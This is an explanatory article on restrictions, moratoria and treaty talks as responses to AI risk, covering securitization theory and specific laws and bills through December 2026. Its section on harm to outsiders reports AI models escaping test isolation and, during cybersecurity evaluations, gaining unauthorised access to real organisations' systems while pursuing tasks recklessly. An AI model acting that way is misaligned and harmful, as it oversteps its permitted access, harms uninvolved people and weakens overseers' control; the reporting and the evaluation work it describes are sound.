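# Restrictions, moratoria and autonomous weapons talks as responses to AI risk

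## What makes a response to AI risk extraordinary

Technology policy mostly involves trade-offs. A legislature weighs a product's benefits against its harms, writes rules, and revises them if they prove too burdensome or protect too little. Some researchers, campaigners and officials think artificial intelligence (AI) is too dangerous for this approach. They want extraordinary responses, meaning measures that rest on a claim of grave threat and go beyond the usual trade-offs.

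Three such measures are prominent. A restriction is a legal rule that forbids, licenses or sets conditions on making, releasing or using an AI system. Many proposed restrictions concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A moratorium, or pause, halts a named activity for a set time or until a stated condition is met. The third is a treaty on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention.

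The risks behind these proposals include misuse, accidents and loss of control. Through misuse, AI could help people do harm that they could not do alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security, covers bioterrorism and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. In an accident, a system fails in use without anyone intending harm, as when a diagnostic program misses a tumour. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they can no longer correct it or switch it off. People who fear this usually have in mind superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds humans at virtually all intellectual tasks.

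The last risk is that machines will make decisions to kill. In *AI in military decision-making*, Garcia (2025) argues that the most serious long-term danger is integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of armed conflict, already governs killing in war. It requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, call off attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain, and take precautions.

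### How an issue becomes a matter of security

In *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave the standard account of how an issue moves outside the trade-offs of ordinary politics, a process they called securitization. Somebody presents the issue as a threat to survival so that an audience will accept exceptional measures. The account has five parts: the threatened object (the "referent object"), the threat, the speaker who announces it, the audience that accepts or rejects the announcement, and the exceptional measure that acceptance makes possible. Because accurate and false warnings have the same structure, a successful securitization shows that the speaker was persuasive but not whether the danger is real.

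One week in September 2026 provides a clear example. Constantin (2026), in *Trump waves off AI extinction fears, EU wants global rules*, reported that Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just resigned from the AI developer Anthropic, accused Anthropic and its rival OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. These insiders described a threat to humanity and urged a slowdown. President Trump, the audience with the most power to act, said he had no concerns about extinction. He named a different threat, that the United States might lose the AI race to China, and put the American lead at about a year. Days later he also rebuffed a call for a slowdown from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as Hagstrom (2026) reported in *Trump responds to rising AI safety concerns*.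 Members of Congress and the European Commission were more receptive and called for new rules.

The theory gives no firm answer on whether the attempt failed, because its founders said little about who the audience is or what counts as acceptance. *'Securitization' revisited*, a review of the field, treats this as one of the theory's main gaps and describes a useful fix, which is to separate moral support from a formal mandate. The British prime minister Tony Blair, for example, got a formal mandate for the 2003 invasion of Iraq by winning the vote in Parliament, though he did not win over public opinion. Worried employees and sympathetic voters can give a proposed AI pause moral support, but a binding halt also needs a formal mandate.

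Securitization has worked more readily when the threat is to a nation. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025), a paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, counts visa limits on Chinese AI researchers as one of these successes.

### Threat, risk and normal politics

The 1998 theory sorts issues into normal politics and security. Corry (2012), in *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, argued that much policy fits neither group. A threat, such as a hostile army, causes harm directly, while a risk, such as a weak dyke, is a condition that makes harm possible. People can't defeat a weak dyke, so they inspect it and build in a safety margin.

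Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, apply a three-way version of this idea to AI, adapted from work by Mark Rhinard and colleagues:

- **Threat-based securitization** describes direct harm to something valued, calls for defence against it, and justifies secrecy and unconstrained action in the name of survival.
- **Risk-based securitization** describes conditions that could lead to harm and justifies precaution, including safety margins.
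- **Normal politics** treats the issue as governable and trades it off against other goods.

The line between normal and exceptional politics is blurred, and some scholars reject the distinction altogether. It is still useful for distinguishing between two officials who both call AI dangerous but want quite different things done about it.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells gathered 25 "speech acts", including official reports, public statements and press articles, from US government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the media. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "threat", "regulation" and "adversary", then counted how often each code appeared and which codes appeared together. "Regulation" appeared with "risk" 66 times and with "threat" 7 times.

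Official documents differed in whether they emphasized regulation or militarization. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.32% of all codings and "militarization" 1.60%. In a report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.34% and "militarization" 10.67%, and there were 696 references to China. Some of this contrast is to be expected, since an order that sets rules will use regulatory vocabulary and a security commission will discuss adversaries. The study attributes much of the contrast to institutional mandates. It also found that threat language clustered in Trump's first term and risk language under Biden, but calls that evidence inconclusive. The counts measure how officials spoke and don't show whether an audience agreed.

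The scientific texts mostly presented humanity as what was under threat. The authors class a one-sentence 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, which ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as threat-based securitization. Statements from the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of scientists' meetings, also referred to existential risk but asked for research and international governance, and the authors class them as risk-based. Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* instead presented the "free world" as the thing to protect and China as the rival. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply, argues that such writing helps create the dangerous rivalry it describes.

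A government that fears a rival's AI has reason to speed up its own development, while one that fears AI itself has reason to slow down. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence sooner. Such a programme would also be an extraordinary measure, but it wouldn't slow AI development. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells warn that, in the extreme case, a state might strike a rival's data centres to stop it from gaining an insurmountable lead. But concern for national security can also make other countries safer. A government worried about biological attack at home might make AI developers limit their models' abilities in biology, which would make attacks harder elsewhere as well.

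The paper favours risk management, with AI gradually becoming a matter for conventional policymaking. It acknowledges that talk of risk has its own drawbacks, chiefly a diffuse and permanent sense of insecurity. This preference rests on argument and on the history of other securitized issues, not on the 25 texts, which could not have settled the question.

### Drastic measures in ordinary form

A measure can be exceptional in how much it stops or in the form it takes. It is exceptional in form when officials act in secret, escape the usual checks or bypass the normal procedure for making rules. Four cases show how far the two can diverge.

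A duty to label AI-generated text and images stops almost nothing and looks like normal politics, but its motive may still be security. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) mapped which terms appear near one another in official AI policy texts from the European Union, the United States and China, and scored each term by its links to other well-connected terms. In the Chinese texts, labelling scored 0.460, second only to generated content at 0.484. The term most closely tied to *anquan*, which means both safety and security, was "stability". In the EU texts, conformity assessment, a check that a product meets legal requirements, came first at 0.455. In both places, security concerns end up as routine administrative requirements.

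An approval rule is stricter, because no developer may release a frontier model until a regulator agrees. Lawmakers must define which models the rule covers, and a common measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Ten thousand chips that each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, running at 40% of capacity for 100 days, perform about 3.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. A regulator can estimate this figure from the hardware and training time before anyone knows what the model can do.

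Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells place a duty to report training and test results within normal politics, because drug makers and the aviation industry have similar duties. They think a regime in which government registers, monitors and controls every system above a certain capability would probably require securitization first. This distinction is hard to maintain, because medicines regulators already require approval before a drug is sold and monitor it afterwards, under published criteria and subject to appeal in court. An approval rule for AI could be as ordinary in form as drug licensing, even if it blocked a product worth billions.

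An open letter in 2023 demanded a six-month pause. Whether such a pause is extraordinary depends on who orders it. Developers who stop by agreement use no public power. A legislature that passes a pause after debate uses its normal powers, though the effect is drastic. A president who imposes the same pause by emergency decree takes an extraordinary measure.

A treaty that bans a class of weapon outright leaves no room for trade-offs, but the procedure for adopting it is very conventional. Diplomats negotiate it in the open, governments sign it, and parliaments commonly have to ratify it. By contrast, a secret order that let officials read one company's files would be highly exceptional, even though it would stop very little.

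Because form and effect vary separately, a comparison of the three measures has to cover several points at once.

| | Restriction | Moratorium | Treaty on autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it stops | Making, releasing or using certain AI systems, or doing so without a licence or safeguards | A named activity, such as training above a set amount of compute | Making, holding or using some or all autonomous weapons, depending on the text |
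| Who decides | A legislature, often with a regulator to apply the rule | Developers, one government, or several governments together | States, through negotiation and ratification |
| How long it lasts | Usually until lawmakers change it | For a set time or until a stated condition holds | Usually with no built-in end |
| How binding it is | Legally binding within one jurisdiction | Anything from a voluntary promise to a statute or treaty | Legally binding, but only on states that join |
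| How others can check | Tests, documents, audits and inspections | Monitoring of chips and data centres, and reports from staff | Declarations, weapons reviews and inspections, if the text provides for them |

The row on duration distinguishes a moratorium from a ban, which prohibits an activity indefinitely. Calling a restriction a "pause" implies that the activity will resume. If nobody expects the condition for resuming to be met, the pause is effectively a ban.

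### Whether the language itself does harm

Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that AI companies and AI safety organisations may lower safety standards by talking of existential threat. Their argument starts from risk thresholds, the levels of danger above which somebody must act. Engineers can calculate a risk, but in a democracy the public and its representatives decide how much of it to accept. There is a precedent in nuclear power. During an arms race with the Soviet Union, Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk that people accept in routine living.

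AI has no agreed thresholds of that kind. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that developers have instead invoked a race against China and speculative existential risks to justify rapid adoption, including by armed forces. Technical terms are also used more loosely. In safety engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a specific use in a specific setting. AI companies have applied the term to claims such as that a model will not cause "large-scale catastrophe", without giving a figure for how likely a catastrophe would have to be. The Israeli army has used general-purpose models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications when choosing targets in Gaza, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly.

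*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) describes the same effect on lawmaking. Once policymakers equate national security with leadership in AI, they treat a choice with several legitimate answers as a yes-or-no question about the nation's survival, and they tend to decide against regulation.

The evidence is much better against race language than against warnings of extinction. Describing AI development as a race encourages speed, which erodes testing, whereas people who warn of extinction and ask for a pause want to slow development. Khlaaf and Myers West also relied on doubts about what AI models could do, and that part of their case has weakened since 2025. Their complaint about missing thresholds does not depend on those doubts, and it also applies to advocates of a pause. An insider's estimate of a 10% chance of extinction is a personal judgement, and it does not establish what level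 of risk would be low enough to resume development.

Defenders of plain warnings reply that people can describe a large risk accurately without asking for emergency powers. Starr did so when he quantified deaths from nuclear power. Ortega (2025) does so for AI in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*. He names cyberattacks on infrastructure and loss of control as threats to national security, and groups frontier AI development with civilian nuclear power, aviation and hazardous life-science research. He proposes a reporting law under which developers would prepare a "national security case" before deployment and report incidents to a government agency, which would help amend their safety procedures.

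*Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012), a study of how people talk about global warming, found that apocalyptic images rarely led to exceptional measures and mostly contributed to routine risk management. But it also found that the images gave this routine management its legitimacy, so reformers who prefer routine procedures may still need alarming images to justify them.

The reply is most convincing for restrictions, which can be modelled on drug and aviation law. It is weaker for a worldwide halt under an agency with power over every large training run, because no existing industry regulator has that reach. Anyone who proposes such a halt has to show that the danger is grave and that ordinary lawmaking would come too late.

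## Legal restrictions on AI: the main kinds

Ordinary lawmaking has already produced restrictions on AI. Some forbid a single use, while others would keep a finished model off the market until an official approves it. They are easiest to sort first by trigger, meaning the fact that brings a developer or user under the rule, and then by what they forbid. Five kinds cover most of the laws and bills under discussion in December 2026.

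### Bans on particular uses

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, originally listed eight forbidden practices:

- manipulating people by hidden or deceptive means into decisions likely to cause serious harm
- exploiting weaknesses that come from age, disability or poverty
- scoring people's social behaviour and then treating them badly in unrelated settings
- predicting from a personality profile alone that someone will commit a crime
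- building face-recognition databases by scraping images indiscriminately
- inferring emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- inferring race, politics, religion or sexuality from biometric data
- real-time face recognition and similar biometric identification by police in public places, with exceptions such as searches for abduction victims

Some legal restrictions apply to particular uses of AI, regardless of how powerful the model is. For example, an employer may not use software to infer the moods of call-centre staff from their voices, but may use the same software on customers who call in, subject to lighter duties such as telling them about it.

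National authorities enforce the list and can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The bans have applied since February 2025. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to ban, from 2 December 2026, systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The same deal delayed the duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Act excludes military, defence and national security uses, so it doesn't cover autonomous weapons.

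### Duties triggered by compute or company size

The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP of compute poses "systemic risk", meaning that its failures or misuse could do harm across the EU. The European Commission can also designate a smaller model as a systemic risk, and a developer can argue that its large model poses no such risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must test them, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

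California set its threshold ten times higher. The governor signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, with effect from 1 January 2026 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers anyone who trains or starts to train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total, so a developer that uses 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train a model and adds 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> the next year comes under the law. "Large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, have heavier duties.

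Under SB 53, a large developer must publish a "frontier AI framework" that explains how it identifies and reduces catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. The developer must also publish a risk summary for each new model by the day of release, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

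*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, explains that companies write their own safety procedures because they hold most of the technical knowledge, and officials get information to check them. A company that breaks its own framework also breaks the law, but it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The penalty is at most $1 million per violation, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

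New York copied most of this in its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. The governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amended text, published by the New York State Senate as the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, keeps California's thresholds but allows only 72 hours to report an incident and raises the maximum penalty to $3 million for repeat violations. It also forbids a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the regulator's costs. This requirement is closer to registration than to a licence, because the statement covers ownership and contact details and involves no judgement on whether the model is safe. Illinois has enacted a similar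 law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Small differences in wording can change which harms meet a law's definition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the state laws with the Great American AI Act, a federal draft from mid-2026, and found that the draft left out the words "single incident". If a model carried out two unconnected cyberattacks that each destroyed $600 million of property, neither attack would meet the state definition, but the two might count together under the federal draft.

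### Approval before release

An approval rule applies when a developer plans to release a model. OpenAI called for licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. In 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed compulsory testing at the US Department of Energy for every model above a compute threshold, with steep daily fines for developers that released such a model untested, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

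Senator Adam Schiff introduced the newest version, the MONITOR Act, on 3 December 2026, the date of his news release (Targeted News Service). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes it as a full licensing regime for advanced models. Independent verification organisations, private bodies that check a developer's safety work, would examine the models, and a new regulator in the Commerce Department could block dangerous ones. The bill has not become law. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and Schiff would have to introduce it again.

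Hashim and his co-authors add that the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, reports that OpenAI held back the general release of its GPT-5.6 model in 2026. At the government's request, the company first previewed the model to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. Axios reported on 8 July that the administration had cleared a broad launch. No statute required OpenAI to wait. Such requests have no published criteria, deadline or appeal process, all of which a licensing law could supply. The MONITOR Act would therefore be a more conventional form of regulation than current practice, though stricter on paper.

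Since August 2023, companies in China have had to complete a security assessment and register their algorithm with the authorities to offer the public a generative AI service capable of influencing opinion. China's economic planning agency said on 3 November 2026 that the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"* (2026). How strict the new rules will be depends on texts that Chinese lawmakers have yet to adopt.

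### Powers to inspect and to limit capability growth

A rule that requires approval only for release does not cover what a developer does with a model internally. Two proposals in the US House of Representatives would apply earlier.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by Sara Jacobs, Don Beyer and Celeste Maloy, the only Republican of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before external release. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties. The outline, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs published in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), also includes civil penalties and emergency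 authority over models that pose a "serious and immediate danger".

The draft's most unusual power would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make a company set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that it could in effect ban fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without people. They also identify the draft's main weakness, which is that the emergency powers would start almost at once but most of the other measures would take 18 months.

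The FRONTIER Act is milder and has existed in two versions. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the original on 23 July 2026, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as referred to two House committees. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) describes its provisions. Developers would publish a report on each new frontier model and tell a Commerce Department official about safety incidents. Government-licensed independent verifiers would check the largest developers. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to suspend or restrict a developer's training or deployment, according to the critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*. The critique argues that the bill gives a long list of tasks to a barely defined office.

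Trahan released a revision in November, without Obernolte as a formal sponsor. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *Policy can still work on short timelines* that it adds a category of catastrophic risk for recursive self-improvement, in which AI trains a more powerful successor on its own. The revision still contains no binding federal safety standards.

The proposals differ on who should do the checking. SAFE relies on government staff, while MONITOR and FRONTIER rely on private verifiers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a review of another federal blueprint, notes that there are only about five frontier laboratories. With so few to check, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch.

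### Controls on chips

Governments can also restrict the resources developers need to train a model. Some American towns have stopped the construction of data centres, but the most developed control of this kind is the US export regime for AI chips, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security has run since October 2022. Under its rules, a chip's performance score is its speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence for export to China, as do some less powerful chips that pack enough performance into a small area.

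The rules on which chips need a licence are separate from the rules on how the bureau decides applications. In January 2026 the bureau replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for many chips that score below 21,000. The licence threshold did not change, but these chips went from almost certain refusal to possible approval. Violators risk civil fines of up to twice the value of the sale and, for deliberate breaches, 20 years in prison.

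The executive can loosen these export rules by itself, so some senators want Congress to write them into law. The bipartisan U.S. Senate bill *Artificial Intelligence Oversight of Verified Exports and Restrictions* would make the Commerce Department require licences to export certain chips. Enforcement is a separate problem. In early December 2026, members of Congress questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips allegedly diverted to China through a company called Megaspeed. He said he had not known of any diversion.

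Export controls also differ from the other four kinds by slowing foreign developers while leaving American companies free to train models of any size.

| Law or bill | Trigger | Authority | Penalty or sanction | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | A listed use | National authorities | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover | In force |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designation | European Commission | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover | In force |
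| SB 53 | More than 10<sup>26</sup> operations; extra duties above $500 million revenue | California Attorney General; Office of Emergency Services receives reports | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act | Same as SB 53 | New York Attorney General and an office in the Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | New Commerce Department regulator | No release without approval | Bill |
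| SAFE AI Act | Internal or external use of a frontier model | Commerce Secretary and CAISI | Civil penalties, blocked release, liability | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act | Development of frontier models; extra duties for the largest developers | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million per violation per day (July version) | July bill in committee; revision released in November |
| Chip export controls | Performance score of an exported chip | Bureau of Industry and Security | Civil fines, prison | In force |

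### The dispute over state laws

In the United States, only states have laws in force that impose safety duties on frontier developers. Federal law can override state law, which lawyers call preemption, and federal policymakers have argued since 2025 about whether it should. A federal "floor" sets minimum duties and lets states add to them, while a "ceiling" stops states from adding more.

The early attempts would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. In June 2025 a Senate committee tried to make broadband funding conditional on a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to Transformer's *The moratorium fight continues*. The moratorium would have halted state lawmaking on AI but not AI development itself. The Senate removed it the next month by 99 votes to 1. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI regulation. An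 executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and New York's governor signed the RAISE Act just over a week later, according to PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026).

In 2026, proposals to preempt state AI laws began to include federal safety rules in exchange. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), that act could have overridden all three state frontier laws. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had narrower preemption and left states free to regulate deployment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*. In *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, Stan (2026) reported that Senate negotiators were working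 in September on a draft that would let the federal government block unsafe models and override state AI laws.

Supporters of preemption want one set of rules for a product that companies sell nationwide. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat who backed the July bill, contrasted uniform standards with a "fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). Opponents fear that Congress will replace strong state laws with weak federal ones. In a letter from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition of advocacy groups asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that set a floor.

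A patchwork of state laws is less of a concern for frontier AI than for AI in general, because California and New York use the same compute and revenue thresholds and nearly the same definitions. The concern will grow if the states diverge. In November 2026, California's politicians proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside laboratories, which few other states are likely to copy exactly. Opponents of federal preemption are ahead for now, since none of the three main federal proposals would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call this change remarkable.

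### One model under three sets of rules

A hypothetical California company with $2 billion in annual revenue wants to sell a new model in both Europe and the United States. Training the model for 100 days on 100,000 chips, ten times as many as in the earlier compute example, takes about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The run passes the EU threshold on day 3 and California's on day 29.

The company's European duties begin before training. It must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, which it knows as soon as it reserves the chips. Before it sells the model in Europe, it has to test it, reduce the systemic risks, secure it and prepare technical documents. It doesn't need approval to launch, but the Commission can demand information, evaluate the model itself and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. If the company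 refuses, it could be fined up to 3% of turnover, or $60 million.

In California, the company counts as a frontier developer from the start of training because it intends to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Its revenue makes it a large frontier developer, so it must publish a framework and follow it. By release day it must also publish a report on the model that summarizes the catastrophic risks it assessed and any outside testers' part in the work. SB 53 gives no official the power to stop the launch. If the framework rules out releasing a model with certain dangerous abilities and the company releases one anyway, the Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million, a sixtieth of the maximum European fine.

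Under the MONITOR Act, the company would have to submit the model to an independent verification organisation and could not release it without federal approval. California's duties would still apply because the bill would not override stronger state laws. Until Congress passes such a law, federal officials can ask the company to hold back the model, as they asked OpenAI. The company would probably agree, because frontier developers depend heavily on the government's goodwill.

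Today, only Europe could force this model off the market under its AI rules, most likely after launch. Only the MONITOR Act would make the company wait before launching it.

### When a licence becomes a moratorium and a threshold becomes a ban

A licensing requirement and a moratorium both block an activity until some condition is met. The difference is whether developers can meet that condition now. If a regulator approves most models within 60 days, developers face a delay. If it demands proof of safety that no existing method can supply, nobody can get a licence, and the rule is a moratorium until the science improves. A regulator with too few staff to process applications could unintentionally have the same effect.

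Lawmakers can prevent a testing requirement from turning into a moratorium through neglect by setting a deadline for the tests. The blueprint that the Institute for Security and Technology reviewed would let a developer release its model if the government evaluator ran late. But if CAISI lacked the staff to finish on time, developers could release models without completed tests. Congress would have to choose between the risk that dangerous models are released untested and the risk that safe ones are delayed.

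A licensing delay, however long, would halt only the activity that needs the licence. A developer that cannot release a model can still train it, use it internally and start on the next one. A slow licence under the MONITOR Act would therefore amount to a moratorium on release. Under the SAFE AI Act, a slow evaluation could also delay internal use. That would come much closer to halting development, especially if a company relies on its newest model to build the next.

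SB 53 and the EU rules use compute thresholds to decide which companies owe duties, and a company that fulfils those duties may train a model as large as it likes. Some proposed treaties instead contain a compute cap, which would forbid every training run above it. A threshold effectively becomes a cap if the duties above it are impossible to fulfil, or if the penalty for exceeding it is high enough to deter everyone. The current laws are far from that point. Above 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California mostly requires companies to produce documents, and the $1 million penalty is 0.05% of the hypothetical company's revenue.

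The SAFE AI Act's limits on capability growth are harder to classify, because the same clause could support very different orders. CAISI might let capabilities grow at their recent pace, which would restrict almost nothing, or allow no growth at all, which would be a moratorium even though Congress had never voted on one by name.

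## The case for and against legal restrictions

The argument for restricting frontier AI by law has four premises:

1. AI can do serious harm whose cost its makers do not bear.
2. Competition keeps companies from being careful enough unaided.
3. A regulator can tell dangerous systems from safe ones in time to act.
4. The harm avoided exceeds the benefit lost.

Some restrictions depend on these premises more than others. An approval rule depends heavily on measuring what a model can do, which a ban on reading employees' emotions doesn't require. A disclosure law such as California's SB 53 puts little burden on developers, so even a modest benefit would justify it.

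### Harm to outsiders

In 2026 AI models harmed outsiders while developers were testing them. OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems. Anthropic added a fourth case in a fuller assessment in September. All four happened during cybersecurity exercises in which the models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

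The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, also had an incident, in a cyber test for which it had deliberately enabled internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. It resumed most testing about two months later, after tightening internet access and starting to monitor runs live, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

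The people harmed in these cases had not agreed to take part. But nothing Anthropic reported comes near the 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage that California's law treats as catastrophic. Anthropic found no sign in its four cases that the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to hide what they did, and it believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four. The incidents are therefore good evidence of harm to outsiders but much weaker evidence that AI could escape human control.

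In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. After further investigation, it had concluded by September that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment this severe.

Liability gives a company a reason to avoid harming outsiders, but courts can't make it pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion. The owners can lose no more than the company's value, so their expected loss is at most $500 million, and a release that earns $1 billion looks profitable to them. This gap disappears for harms the company could pay for in full. The case for adding restrictions to liability is therefore strongest for catastrophes.

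### Competition and care

A developer that spends three more months on testing loses three months of sales, while much of the benefit goes to strangers. If its rivals don't wait, it may lose customers too. Customers punish some kinds of carelessness. A bank, for example, won't keep paying for a model that gets its accounts wrong. But the organisations that Claude models broke into were not acting as Anthropic's customers.

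Anthropic is a useful test of voluntary commitments because it has long presented itself as the cautious developer. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a dispute between Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei. Calvin complained that the company had abandoned its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary flexibility and listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to its Mythos model and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Companies do sometimes give up revenue for safety, but they can also withdraw a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, which they cannot do with a legal requirement.

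Another test is how good a careful company's safety evidence is. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's claim that as of July 2026 there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, meaning models acting on aims their developers did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

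METR's review was fairly light. It relied only on Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, though it removed nothing. METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, it will rise as developers make them more capable.

Competition helps explain why developers keep building more capable models before they have a proven alignment method. Anthropic partly concedes this, since it supports a coordinated and verifiable approach to pacing frontier development. But competition may not be why the evidence is inadequate. Anthropic calls alignment "unsettled science", and a company without rivals would have had no proven method either.

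### What a regulator can know

Compute thresholds become outdated. Researchers at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had halved the compute needed to reach a given level of performance in language models about every eight months. If that rate continued, a developer could match a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today using only 1.25 × 10<sup>25</sup> in two years, well below California's threshold. Regulators can lower the number or, as in the EU, designate smaller models one at a time. Compute works reasonably well as a first filter, but someone still has to examine what the model does.

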